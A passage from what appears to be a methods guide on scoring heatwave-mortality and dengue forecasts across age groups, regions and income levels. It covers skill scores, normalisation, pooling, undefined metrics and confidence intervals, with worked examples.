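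The averages also hide poorer detection for older people in Madrid province, which has 7 million inhabitants. The all-age run detected 27 of the province's 32 level 1 heatwaves, while the run for people aged 65 and over detected only 20 of 32, though it raised just one false alarm.

Xu and colleagues tested provincial age groups only in Badajoz, Córdoba, Madrid, Seville and Zaragoza, the five provinces with the most heatwaves. They sensibly chose these to have enough heatwaves for each group, and the five account for 207 of the 255 provincial heatwaves. But this excluded all four provinces with coastal capitals, including Barcelona, which has 5.9 million people and had four heatwaves. The provincial age results are therefore evidence only about hot inland Spain.

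### Why recall rose for under-65s

One possible explanation is that deaths under 65 are rare. This is a hypothesis, and it has two parts.

Labels are noisy when deaths are rare, as the calculation for Toledo showed. At the death rate used there, the city of Seville has about 17 deaths a day. If we assume that 15% of them are people under 65, that age group has about 2.5 deaths a day, about as few as the whole city of Toledo. Chance alone would then produce many deadly labels and a high base rate.

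The network could also raise more alarms when deaths are rare. With a baseline of 2.5 deaths, the level 1 threshold is 2.9, so predicting just 0.4 deaths above the baseline on one day of a heatwave triggers an alarm. Raising an alarm for nearly every heatwave increases recall, whereas a higher base rate alone would not.

In the published counts, both the number of deadly heatwaves (hits plus misses) and the number of alarms (hits plus false alarms) were higher for under-65s than for all ages, but the difference was much larger for alarms. The higher recall for under-65s therefore came with many more false alarms, and the system was no better at telling deadly heatwaves from harmless ones.

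The smallest cities fit the noise explanation well. Orense has 105,000 people, so under the same assumptions about 0.4 people under 65 die there each day. A single death passes both thresholds, and the chance of at least one death in five days is 86%. In the under-65 run, the same nine of Orense's ten heatwaves counted as deadly at both levels, as did 13 of 14 in Alicante. In Madrid, where death counts are much larger, 118 of 166 reached level 1 but only 78 reached level 2. The rise in recall was also smaller in the provinces (7.0%), which have more deaths than their capitals.

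Noise is unlikely to be the only cause. The run for people aged 65 and over had as many level 1 heatwaves as the run for under-65s, even though most deaths occur in the older group. This is probably because heat raises older people's deaths by a larger percentage. Heat may also have had a real effect on younger people, such as those who work outdoors.

To check whether the labels reflect heat or noise, one could apply the same 15% and 30% rules to five-day summer spells without a heatwave, separately for each age group. If under-65s get the deadly label almost as often in these spells as in heatwaves, their labels are mostly noise. Spain's MoMo system publishes daily deaths by province and age group, so anyone could run this test for the provinces.

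### Comparing errors between ages

Forecasts of death counts have a similar problem, because the size of the error depends on how many people die. In *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting*, Robben and Barigou (2026) forecast weekly deaths among women in twelve French regions for ten age groups, from 50–54 to 95 and over. Their model starts from a seasonal baseline for each region and age group, then adds the effects of temperature and influenza.

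They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in weeks of severe heat. These were weeks in which at least one of four temperature measures was in the top 2.5% for the region. The RMSE was 2.85 deaths per region and week at ages 50–54 and 12.71 at 85–89. (They call these errors out-of-sample, but describe models fitted to the whole period from 1990 to 2019, so the model may have trained on the weeks it was scored on.)

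The forecast looks four and a half times worse for the older women, but many more of them die each week. The paper doesn't give expected deaths by age, so the table uses invented figures of 8 and 100.

| | Ages 50–54 | Ages 85–89 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in deaths per region and week | 2.85 | 12.71 |
| Expected deaths (invented) | 8 | 100 |
| RMSE as a share of expected deaths | 36% | 13% |
| Error from chance alone (√expected deaths) | 2.8 | 10 |
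| RMSE divided by the error from chance | 1.0 | 1.3 |

As a share of expected deaths, the error is almost three times larger for the younger women. But with only eight deaths a week, chance alone produces an error of 2.8, so no model could do much better. The forecast for women aged 85–89 has more room for improvement. Hospital planners can still use the raw error to judge how many patients the forecast might miss, but it can't show which group the model forecasts better.

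The error also has to be small compared with the effect of heat. Robben and Barigou estimate the relative risk in a very hot week for each region and age group. In Île-de-France, the region around Paris, it is 1.16 at ages 50–54 and 1.54 at 85–89. With the invented figures, heat would add 8 × 0.16 = 1.3 deaths in the younger group and 100 × 0.54 = 54 in the older one, spread over up to four weeks. The extra 1.3 deaths are fewer than the error of 2.85, so a forecast that ignored heat would score about as well for women aged 50–54.

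A temporal holdout in the same paper gave a similar result. Robben and Barigou trained their model on 1990 to 2014 and forecast 2015 to 2019 using the observed temperatures and influenza rates. The reference is their seasonal baseline, which excludes weather and influenza. At ages 85–89, the full model reduced the RMSE from 13.73 to 12.62, a skill score of 0.08. At ages 50–54, the RMSE was 3.06 for the baseline and 3.07 for the full model, so the skill score rounds to zero.

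Skill scores make comparisons between age groups fairer because each group has its own reference. Coverage, the share of true counts that fall inside the forecast ranges, also doesn't depend directly on the size of the counts. When the model also had to simulate future temperatures and influenza, its 95% ranges contained 91% of the true counts at ages 50–54 and 95% at 85–89. The ranges were therefore slightly too narrow for the younger women, which can't be detected from the RMSE.

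### Sex, income and other groups

DeepTherm's city data list deaths separately for men and women, but Xu and colleagues added the two together. Testing the forecasts by sex would therefore need no new data, and it would be worth doing because ISGlobal estimates 46.7% more heat deaths among women than among men in Europe in summer 2024.

Scores by sex also have to be split by age. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022* estimates that women had 56% more heat deaths than men that summer, relative to population. But the rate was higher in men up to age 79 and in women only from age 80. Part of the overall gap exists because women live longer.

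The same effect can create a false difference in accuracy. Suppose a forecast is off by 10% for people over 80 and by 30% for everyone younger, regardless of sex. If people over 80 account for 60% of women's deaths and 40% of men's, the average error is 18% for women and 22% for men. The forecast seems more accurate for women, although its error is the same for men and women of the same age.

Wrotek, Marginean and colleagues (2025), in *From inequalities to vulnerability paradoxes*, avoided this by fitting separate temperature–mortality curves for men and women in three age bands (25–64, 65–84, and 85 and over) in Madrid and Warsaw. Their Madrid data included 106,420 deaths over ten summers. Even in a city that large, this is only about 70 deaths a day, or an average of 12 in each of the six groups.

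Forecasts are harder to score by income and education. Wrotek and colleagues report that most studies find a higher risk for people with lower socioeconomic status, but that few death records include education. Testers often have to use the district's average income instead. The resulting score covers everyone in poor districts, including some well-off people, and leaves out poor people who live elsewhere.

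Using small areas would reduce this mixing. Mistry and Gasparrini forecast heat deaths for 37,473 areas in England and Wales with about 1,500 residents each. Researchers could easily group these forecasts by local income, but scoring them would be difficult because published death counts usually cover much larger areas.

### Hidden counts and empty cells

Statistical offices often withhold small counts to protect privacy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, withholds state and county counts from one to nine in its public death database.

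Suppose a group has 12, 8, 11, 7 and 12 deaths in five weeks, an average of 10, and the office hides every count below 10. Dropping the hidden weeks raises the average to 11.7, so a correct forecast of 10 looks 14% too low. Counting them as zero lowers the average to 7, so the same forecast looks 43% too high. Younger groups are affected most because their counts are smallest. The tester can ask for totals over longer periods, or send the office the scoring code to run on the full data and return only the scores.

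Death counts also get very small when a tester splits the population by several characteristics at once. In the French example, a region has 8 expected deaths a week among women aged 50–54. Each region contains about eight districts, called départements, so the average is one death per district per week, and 37% of weeks have none. With daily data, 87% of days have none, so a useless forecast of zero deaths every day would be right 87% of the time.

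Ranges can look good for the same reason. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates 28-day forecasts made in real time. For one target, zero counts were so common that the 95% ranges almost always included zero, which makes high coverage easy to reach.

For yes-or-no forecasts such as DeepTherm's, splitting deaths by age doesn't reduce the number of heatwaves, but it can leave a city with no harmless ones. All nine of Barcelona's heatwaves were deadly at level 1 in the under-65 run, and DeepTherm raised an alarm for all nine. Its precision and recall were perfect, but a system that raised an alarm for every heatwave would have scored the same. In six of the twelve cities, the under-65 run had at most two harmless heatwaves, so there is almost no evidence there of whether DeepTherm can recognise one.

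### Partial pooling

Testers with many small groups can merge them all, which hides differences, or score each one alone, which produces mostly noise. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves it furthest where the group has little data.

The ratio of observed to forecast deaths is 1 when the forecast is right. A simple form of partial pooling adds the same number of imaginary deaths to both counts, as if the forecast had been exactly right for them. With 20 imaginary deaths, the pooled ratio is (observed + 20) / (forecast + 20). The two cells below are invented.

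| Cell | Forecast deaths | Observed deaths | Ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 50–54 in one district | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 28 / 24 = 1.17 |
| Women aged 85–89 in one region | 400 | 480 | 1.20 | 500 / 420 = 1.19 |

The small cell had 8 deaths, twice the forecast of 4. If that forecast is correct, chance produces 8 or more deaths about 5% of the time, so a table with 100 such cells would contain about five with counts that high. The large cell's error is much harder to explain by chance, and pooling hardly changes it.

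The number 20 should be estimated from the data. If the ratios differ between cells much more than chance would produce, the differences are probably real and the number should be smaller. It also matters which cells the tester pools, because under-65s in one region probably have more in common with under-65s in the next region than with older people in their own.

Pooling can also hide a real failure. If the forecast for the women aged 50–54 really is half what it should be, the pooled ratio of 1.17 makes it look acceptable. Testers should therefore publish the observed and forecast counts next to the pooled ratio.

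The models can also pool data. In the German model of Wang and colleagues, each age and sex group has the same baseline death rate and the same response to temperature in every district, which is full pooling across districts. DeepTherm's under-65 run for Orense does no pooling across regions and is trained only on Orense's few deaths.

Robben and Barigou estimate a temperature curve for each region, with a penalty when neighbouring regions' curves differ. The penalty cut the effective number of parameters from 1,437 to 1,339 and left the error almost unchanged in all twelve regions. The benefit would probably be greater for small districts, which have less data than these large regions. The model also assumes that heat sensitivity rises with age in the same pattern everywhere. Only a score for each age group in each region would show where that assumption fails.

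### Scores by age from real-time forecasts

Scores by age group for forecasts issued before the event are hard to find. The Brazilian dengue challenge can't provide any, because its teams forecast only the total cases in each state.

Forecaster.Health could be scored by age and sex, since it issues separate forecasts for each group. Its developers call these forecasts reliable even for vulnerable groups, but their conference abstract on the same work, *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2024* (Janoš, Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues, 2025), doesn't report accuracy by age or sex. Seven days ahead, the system separated warning days from other days with an AUC above 0.8 in most regions. It could generally predict the number of heat deaths at least six days ahead, but only one or two days ahead when temperatures were in the top 5%.

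A score by age should compare the archived forecasts with registered deaths in each age group, so that errors in other groups can't cancel out a mistake in the curve for people over 85, for example.

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports scores for each of the four age groups in an epidemic model, from a single 14-day forecast dated 17 July 2022. The error measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which is related to the WIS but uses the whole forecast distribution. It is computed on the logarithm of the counts, which makes groups of different sizes easier to compare. The average score ranged from 0.43 for people aged 65 and over to 0.50 for those aged 45–64.

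The 95% ranges contained the observed value on 13 of 14 days (93%) for ages 25–44, 12 days (86%) for ages 0–24, and 11 days (79%) for each of the two older groups. The groups therefore differ by only one or two days, and all four were scored over the same fortnight. The test would have to be repeated from many forecast dates to show that the ranges are too narrow for older people.

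## Building the table of scores

Testing a forecast on several years, places and population groups produces a separate score for each stratum. A tester can publish these scores in a per-region table, along with event counts and reference scores. The same layout works for age groups and years. Readers should be able to tell from the table whether a low score comes from a poor forecast, a region that is hard to forecast or too little data.

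### The columns

Each row needs seven entries. What goes into them depends on whether the forecast is an alarm or a count.

| Column | Heatwave alarms | Weekly dengue counts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | Heatwaves | Weeks, and the number of seasons they come from |
| Events | Deadly heatwaves | Reported cases |
| Base rate | Share of heatwaves that were deadly | Cases per 100,000 people per season |
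| Model's score | Accuracy | WIS divided by total cases |
| Reference's score | Accuracy of a constant rule (always or never raise the alarm) | The same score for the seasonal average or last year's curve |
| Skill | 1 − model's mistakes / reference's mistakes | 1 − model's WIS / reference's WIS |
| Interval | 95% interval for the skill | 95% interval for the skill |

The tester should choose the constant rule for each region from its training years. Choosing whichever rule did better in the test years uses information that the model didn't have.

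The caption should define an event and state the test years, how far ahead the forecasts were made, and whether the model used forecast or recorded weather. Changing any of these can change every number in the table.

### An example with four regions

Here is an invented table for a heatwave alarm.

| Region | Heatwaves | Deadly | Base rate | Model's accuracy | Reference's accuracy | Skill | 95% interval |
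|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 48 | 40% | 75% | 60% (never alarm) | 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| Coast | 40 | 32 | 80% | 80% | 80% (always alarm) | 0.00 | −0.63 to 0.39 |
| Hills | 12 | 0 | 0% | 75% | 100% (never alarm) | undefined (3 mistakes against 0) | none |
| Islands | 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 60% (always alarm) | 0.50 | −1.00 to 0.87 |

With only the accuracy column, the model seems to work about equally well everywhere, at 75% to 80%. The other columns give a different picture. On the Coast, the model is no better than a constant alarm. In the Islands it has the highest skill, but only because it made one mistake in five heatwaves and the constant alarm made two. North is the only region where the table gives reasonable evidence that the model helps. (The intervals are approximate and treat the heatwaves as independent. The next section deals with intervals properly.)

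It also helps to print the four counts behind the scores, in a second table or a supplement.

| Region | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct non-alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 36 | 12 | 18 | 54 | 67% | 75% | 71% |
| Coast | 30 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 83% | 94% | 88% |
| Hills | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Islands | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 86% |

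Readers can calculate any other score from these counts, as in the earlier comparison of DeepTherm's age groups.

### When a score is undefined

Every stratum in the test needs a row in the table, even if it had no deadly heatwaves. The Hills had none, so its recall is 0 / 0, which is undefined. But the model raised false alarms for three of the region's twelve harmless heatwaves, and those errors would be missing from the results if the tester left out the row.

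| Situation | Undefined scores | What to print instead |
|---|---|---|
| No events | Recall, F1 | Number of false alarms and of harmless cases |
| No alarms | Precision | Number of missed events |
| Every case was an event | False alarm rate | Hits and misses |
| The reference made no mistakes | Skill | Both numbers of mistakes |
| No reported dengue cases | Any error divided by cases | The forecast total, next to the zero |
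| Nothing to score | All | "No heatwaves in the test years" |
| The statistical office hid the counts | All | "Withheld" |

Some software returns 0 for an undefined score, which can distort later averages. In the example, the average recall of the three regions with deadly heatwaves is 90%. Counting the Hills as 0% lowers the average over four regions to 67%, although the model missed no deadly heatwaves there.

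A dash in a table of scores is ambiguous unless it is explained. *Ensemble Approaches for Robust and Generalizable Short-Term Forecasts of Dengue Fever* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the global dengue study, lists the errors of 13 models in each province. Mexico City and Tlaxcala have dashes for all 13. Both lie above 2,000 metres, where dengue is rare, so there were probably no cases to divide by. The Malaysian state of Malacca has dashes for only five models, which must have a different cause. A national average for those five models covers fewer states than an average for the other eight, so the two are not quite comparable.

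### Which scores can be compared between rows

For many common scores, comparing regions down the score column to find the worst one is misleading, though readers will naturally do it.

Absolute errors and the WIS grow with the number of cases. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* compares five ways of estimating current cases before all the reports have arrived. Every method had an RMSE below 100 in Roraima, the least populous state, and between about 28,000 and 45,000 in São Paulo, the most populous. This difference mostly reflects how many cases each state has.

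R² depends on how much the outcome varies locally, so two regions with equally large forecast errors can have very different scores. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed counts. For example, if the root mean squared error is 10 cases in both regions, but weekly counts have a standard deviation of 50 in one and 12 in the other, R² is 1 − 100/2,500 = 0.96 in the first and 1 − 100/144 = 0.31 in the second.

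A simple rule can also have a high R². In the Peruvian test by Mills and colleagues, forecasts that repeated the current month's count had an R² of 0.74, the same as the model with the best WIS. Dengue rates differ so much between provinces and seasons that last month's number explains most of the variation. The model was much better at identifying months with a high dengue rate, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.68 for the simple rule.

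Precision and F1 depend on the base rate. With the same recall and false alarm rate as in the North (75% and 25%), the model's F1 would be 83% in a region where 80% of heatwaves are deadly and 38% in one where 10% are. Recall and the false alarm rate are easier to compare between rows, as long as the reader looks at both.

### Making rows comparable

There are four common ways to remove the effect of size.

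| Method | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against a local reference | 1 − model's error / reference's error | Depends on how good the reference is in that region |
| Weekly relative error | Average of (absolute error / observed count) | Undefined in weeks without cases, and quiet weeks count as much as peaks |
| Error on logarithms | Average difference between ln(forecast + 1) and ln(observed + 1), ignoring the sign | A few cases in a small region can count as much as thousands in a large one |
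| Normalised WIS | Sum of weekly WIS / total cases | Undefined without cases, and very high after an unexpectedly quiet season |

The Brazilian challenge uses the last of these. Coelho gives the formula as WISnorm = (WIS₁ + WIS₂ + … + WIS_T) / Y, where T is the number of weeks in the test season and Y is the season's total cases. The example below applies the formula to two invented states over four weeks.

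| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 2,000, 4,000, 2,500, 1,500 | 50, 80, 40, 30 |
| Weekly WIS of the model | 400, 900, 500, 200 | 12, 20, 14, 14 |
| Summed WIS | 2,000 | 60 |
| Total cases | 10,000 | 200 |
| Normalised WIS | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Normalised WIS of last year's curve | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Skill | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The summed WIS is 33 times higher in the large state. After normalisation, the small state has the higher error. But last year's curve was much less accurate in the small state, so the model improves on it more there. All three comparisons are correct. A ministry estimating how many hospital beds might be missing needs the raw error, while an official deciding whether to replace last year's curve with the model needs the skill.

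Normalisation doesn't affect the skill, because the total number of cases cancels out. It also can't change which model ranks first in a given state and season, since every model's score is divided by the same number. It does affect averages over several seasons. For a forecast that gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error. If a model forecasts 1,000 cases and 100 occur, its normalised score is 900 / 100 = 9. If it forecasts 100 and 1,000 occur, the score is 900 / 1,000 = 0.9. The season with fewer cases therefore contributes most of the average.

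On a logarithmic scale, two forecasts that are each wrong by a factor of ten get the same error. This is useful when a health agency cares about growth rates, but it can give too much weight to mistakes at small counts. If one is added to every count so that zeros can be scored, forecasting 3 cases when none occur gives the same error as forecasting 3,999 when 999 occur, even though the second mistake matters far more for hospital capacity.

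Scoring by weekly relative error can change which model looks best within a region. In the Brazilian study of current cases, the model based on Google searches had the lowest RMSE in 12 of 26 states and the lowest percentage error in 17. Infodengue's estimates had the lowest RMSE in 10 states and the lowest percentage error in only 4. RMSE depends mostly on the weeks with the most cases, so Infodengue was probably better at the peaks and the search-based model better in quieter weeks.

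### How far to trust the skill column

Skill is the best single column for comparing regions, but *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) shows that it can be biased when a region has few forecasts. In the paper's example, the model and the reference are equally good and their errors are independent, so the skill should be 0. The expected skill for the mean squared error is instead −2 / (N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. With 100 forecasts it is −0.02, which hardly matters, but with 5 it is −0.67, which makes the model look much worse than the reference. This happens because the reference's errors can all be small by chance when there are few forecasts, which makes the denominator very small. In practice the model and the reference usually miss the same unusual weeks, which should make the bias smaller.

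Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. This is a good reason to print the model's and the reference's scores next to the skill, although their difference again grows with the number of cases.

He also objects that even the best possible forecast often can't reach a skill of 1. For deaths, this affects small regions most. Suppose a region expects 100 deaths a week and the reference has a typical error of 20. Chance alone causes an error of about 10, so even a perfect model has a skill of only 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. In a region that expects 4 deaths a week, chance causes an error of 2. If the reference is wrong by the same percentage as in the first region, apart from chance, its error is about 2.12 and the highest possible skill is 0.06. A skill of 0.05 would therefore be poor in the first region but close to the best possible in the second.

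### Dengue forecasts in over 180 places

The study by Wu and colleagues is one of the largest regional comparisons of dengue forecasts, covering all the provinces of Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, plus Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The researchers scored forecasts made one, two and three months ahead by 11 individual models, including two simple rules, and by two ensembles. One ensemble used settings chosen for each country and the other used the same settings everywhere.

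The error measure is the average absolute error divided by the average number of cases, so it works like the normalised WIS for forecasts without ranges. The paper's main figures rank the 13 models in each province. They mainly show that the ensembles were in the top three more consistently than any individual model, though the improvement in average error was sometimes modest.

No model came first everywhere. One month ahead, the country ensemble had the lowest error in 7 of Brazil's 27 states. According to the preprint's tables, eight other models each came first in at least one of the remaining states. Ranks can also exaggerate tiny gaps. In Goiás, the two ensembles had errors of 18.0% and 18.1%, a difference too small to matter to a health official. Ranking first also doesn't mean a model forecasts well. In Amapá, a standard time-series method tied for the lowest error with the rule that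 repeats the current month's count.

The preprint's tables include results for both simple rules, repeating the current count and using the seasonal average, so a reader can calculate the skill for each state. One month ahead, the country ensemble beat both rules in 25 of the 27 Brazilian states, all but Amapá and Roraima, the two least populous. Three months ahead, it beat repeating the current count in 25 states and the seasonal average in 20, but both in only 18. The table shows three-month results for four of the states.

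| State | Ensemble's error | Error of repeating the current count | Error of the seasonal average | Skill against the current count | Skill against the seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiás | 31.0% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 68.3% | 102.2% | 415.6% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| São Paulo | 64.5% | 113.2% | 44.0% | 0.43 | −0.47 |
| Amapá | 97.5% | 68.6% | 544.3% | −0.42 | 0.82 |

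In São Paulo, the ensemble looks useful against one reference rule and harmful against the other, and each rule gives the opposite result in Amapá. The seasonal average probably did so badly in Amapá and Rio de Janeiro because those states had far fewer cases in the test years, 2019 to 2021, than in earlier epidemics. A fair table would include both rules. Requiring a model to beat both is a strict test, since nobody knows beforehand which rule will do better.

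A forecast of zero cases every month always has an error of exactly 100% on this measure, which makes 100% a useful reference. One month ahead, the country ensemble's error was above 100% in five of the 30 Mexican states with scores, from 102% in Zacatecas to 164% in Baja California. A forecast of zero would be useless for detecting an outbreak, but an error above 100% suggests that a state has too few cases for monthly forecasts.

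The choice of settings also mattered more in some countries than in others. In one-month-ahead forecasts for Malaysia, the ensemble with national settings beat a forecast that repeats the current count in 12 of 15 states, while the ensemble with the same settings for all countries beat it in only 7. An average over all the provinces would mostly hide this difference, because only 15 of them are in Malaysia and 77 are in Thailand.

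The tables have no case counts or intervals, so a reader can't tell how many cases Baja California's 164% is based on. Each Brazilian row covers only three years, or about three dengue seasons.

*Annual global dengue dynamics are related to multi-source factors* sorts regions into four layers by their average number of cases a year, which helps readers compare regions with similar case numbers. It compares normalised RMSE values within each layer and calls a value below 1 good and below 2 satisfactory. The value was below 1 in 65.9% of regions and below 2 in 90.6%. Every region with more than 20,000 cases a year was below 2, while mainland China, in the next layer down, reached about 2.8. But fixed limits can't replace a reference forecast, because a value of 1 may be easy to reach in one region and impossible in another.

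### Brazil's challenges by state

In the 2024 round of the Brazilian challenge, teams could forecast all 27 states or a minimum set of five. *Dengue Forecast Ensemble*, which describes the round, lists the five as Amazonas (north), Ceará (northeast), Goiás (midwest), Minas Gerais (southeast) and Paraná (south). The published comparison, *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, covers five states.

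Choosing one state from each region ensures variety, but it doesn't show how well a model would do in the other 22. The global study gives a rough idea of the difference: its country ensemble had an average one-month error of 23.7% in these five states and 28.1% in all 27. Ceará, Goiás and Paraná each had the lowest error in their region. In the south, the error was 25.0% in Paraná and 48.6% in Rio Grande do Sul. The challenge used different models and forecast a whole season instead of one month ahead, so its gap may have been smaller or larger. Still, a five-row table from 2024 can't support a claim about Brazil as a whole.

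The 2025 round covered every state, so the organisers could publish the full table, with 27 rows for each season. The table would need a column for the seasonal average, because the challenge's skill score compares the ensemble only with the teams' models. That column would show whether the ensemble was worth using in Roraima or Acre.

Such a table would also put announcements from individual teams in context. For example, Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports that its 2025 model had especially strong results in the northeast, midwest and southeast, and the table would show its results in the north and south as well.

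### Forecaster.Health's maps

Quijal-Zamorano and colleagues turned the skill of each region into a number of days, which is easier for a health agency to use. The calculation goes like this:

1. For a region and a given number of days ahead, take the average distance between the observed value and each of the 50 forecasts in the ensemble.
2. Do the same for a reference, which uses the values observed on the same calendar date in each year from 1998 to 2020.
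3. Average both errors over all summer or winter days from 2009 to 2020, and calculate the skill as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's.
4. Repeat for 1 to 15 days ahead, and find the point at which the skill falls to 0.2.

That point is the region's "forecast skill horizon". The horizons given earlier for deaths, 10.5 days in winter and 8.3 days in summer, are for all 147 regions together. At a skill of 0.2, the forecast's error is still 80% of the reference's, so forecasts near the horizon are only slightly better than predictions based on the date alone. The choice of 0.2 strongly affects the summer horizon, because the skill reaches zero only after about 11.5 days.

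The maps show that winter temperature forecasts stay useful two to three days longer in north-eastern Europe than in the south and west, possibly because its continental winters are more persistent. The horizon for deaths follows almost the same pattern, and differs from the temperature horizon by −0.2 to 0.8 days in most regions. In summer, the temperature horizon is similar across the continent, so the gaps of up to two days mentioned earlier come from regional differences in the horizon for deaths.

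Each region has its own reference, so the maps are much easier to compare than raw errors. The reference is slightly too accurate, which makes the skill slightly too low. It includes the year being scored, so one of its 23 differences is always zero, which lowers its error by about 4%. It also uses years after the forecast date.

The maps show how long forecasts stay useful on an average summer day. A health agency cares more about the few hottest days, for which the group later found much shorter horizons. A long horizon also doesn't show that a region's temperature curve is right, because the curve's errors cancel in this test. A table next to the maps could give, for each region, the number of summer days above the temperature at which the fewest people die and the forecast skill on those days alone.

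### Weather errors by country and income

Health forecasts start from weather forecasts, so differences in weather accuracy affect them too. In *SAFE*, Masi and Balestriero (2025) present free software that scores weather forecasts separately for 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four income groups, and land and water. They used it to score six AI weather models on forecasts for 2020, made every 12 hours and up to ten days ahead.

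All six models had unequal errors across every grouping. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, four of the models were worst in low-income countries. At 48 hours, the error of all six models instead increased with a country's income, and this gap widened at longer lead times. A table for a single lead time would have led to a false general conclusion, so a tester should build one for each lead time that a health service uses.

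Masi and Balestriero describe the later pattern as a bias against high-income countries. A simpler explanation is that the score, RMSE, isn't scaled to local conditions, so it tends to be larger where the temperature varies more. Many high-income countries lie at middle latitudes, where the temperature can change by ten degrees within days, while many low-income countries lie in the tropics, where it changes little.

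| | Middle-latitude country | Tropical country |
|---|---|---|
| Model's RMSE | 2.0°C | 0.8°C |
| RMSE of the average for the date | 4.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Skill | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The model's RMSE is two and a half times higher in the middle-latitude country, but judged by skill the model is much more useful there. Masi and Balestriero mention a score without units, the anomaly correlation, which measures how well forecast departures from normal match the real ones. They chose RMSE because it is the standard measure and is close to what the models are trained to minimise. They also don't include a simple reference forecast, so their comparison can't show whether the models do better than the average for the date in any particular country.

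The results also fall short of what a health service needs. The temperatures are for the air about 1.5 kilometres up, and the grid squares are 1.5 degrees wide, or about 170 kilometres at the equator. A square that crosses a border counts towards both countries, so a small country's score partly measures forecasts for its neighbours or the sea. But the software is open, so a service choosing between weather models could use the same method on ground-level temperatures in its own country. The service should add the average temperature for the date as a reference, and score the hottest days in a separate row, since temperature errors matter most on those days.

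## Judging whether differences between strata are real

At level 1, DeepTherm correctly classified 45 of the 53 heatwaves in Córdoba province (85%) and one of the two in Biscay (50%). The gap is 35 points, but one more correct forecast would have put Biscay at 100%. Before explaining a gap like this, a tester should estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

### An interval for each province

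A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The true value here is the share of heatwaves DeepTherm would classify correctly over a very long run of similar heatwaves.

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of heatwaves. It fails in small samples. For Biscay it runs from −19% to 119%. For Alicante, where DeepTherm was right three times out of three, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The interval can be unreliable in larger samples too. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true accuracy is 50%, the interval contains it 95% of the time with 17 cases but only 92% of the time with 40.

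For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar one named after Jeffreys. The textbook formula estimates the noise from the observed accuracy, so a perfect score implies no noise. The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and calculates the standard error from that true accuracy. With x correct forecasts out of n and z = 1.96, this gives:

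- centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For Córdoba, the centre of the interval is (45 + 1.92) / (53 + 3.84) = 0.825. The half-width is 1.96 / 56.84 × √(6.79 + 0.96) = 0.096, so the interval runs from 73% to 92%. The table gives the interval for every province, calculated from the counts in Xu and colleagues' supplement.

| Province | Correct / heatwaves | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
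|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 45 / 53 | 85% | 73–92% |
| Madrid | 40 / 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Badajoz | 43 / 49 | 88% | 76–94% |
| Seville | 28 / 36 | 78% | 62–88% |
| Zaragoza | 13 / 19 | 68% | 46–85% |
| Málaga | 10 / 13 | 77% | 50–92% |
| Toledo | 8 / 11 | 73% | 43–90% |
| Valencia | 8 / 9 | 89% | 56–98% |
| Orense | 5 / 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| Barcelona | 2 / 4 | 50% | 15–85% |
| Alicante | 3 / 3 | 100% | 44–100% |
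| Biscay | 1 / 2 | 50% | 9–91% |

Biscay had only two heatwaves, so its results are compatible with almost any true accuracy. Results from the other small provinces are not much more informative, and Alicante's perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 44%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, recommends the Wilson interval even for three trials. That is slightly optimistic, because a 95% interval can contain the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. If the true accuracy is 94%, the interval from three heatwaves contains it only when all three forecasts are right, which happens 0.94³ = 83% of the time. Brown and colleagues found similar shortfalls at every sample size when the true proportion is close to 0% or 100%.

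Two regions can differ in forecast accuracy even when their intervals overlap, although intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference. If one region has 90 correct forecasts out of 120 and another has 105 out of 120, the intervals are 67–82% and 80–92%. They overlap, but the gap of 12.5 percentage points is 2.5 times its standard error. If the regions were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about 1 in 80 comparisons.

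### Testing all the provinces at once

A chi-square test checks whether the twelve results are compatible with a single accuracy shared by every province:

1. Pool the provinces. DeepTherm was right in 206 of 255 heatwaves, or 80.8%.
2. Calculate the number of correct forecasts each province would have at that accuracy. For Córdoba it is 53 × 0.808 = 42.8.
3. Square the difference between the observed and expected numbers, and divide by n × 0.808 × 0.192. For Córdoba this gives (45 − 42.8)² / 8.2 = 0.58.
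4. Add up the twelve results, which come to 9.6.
5. Compare the total with the chi-square distribution for 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of provinces.

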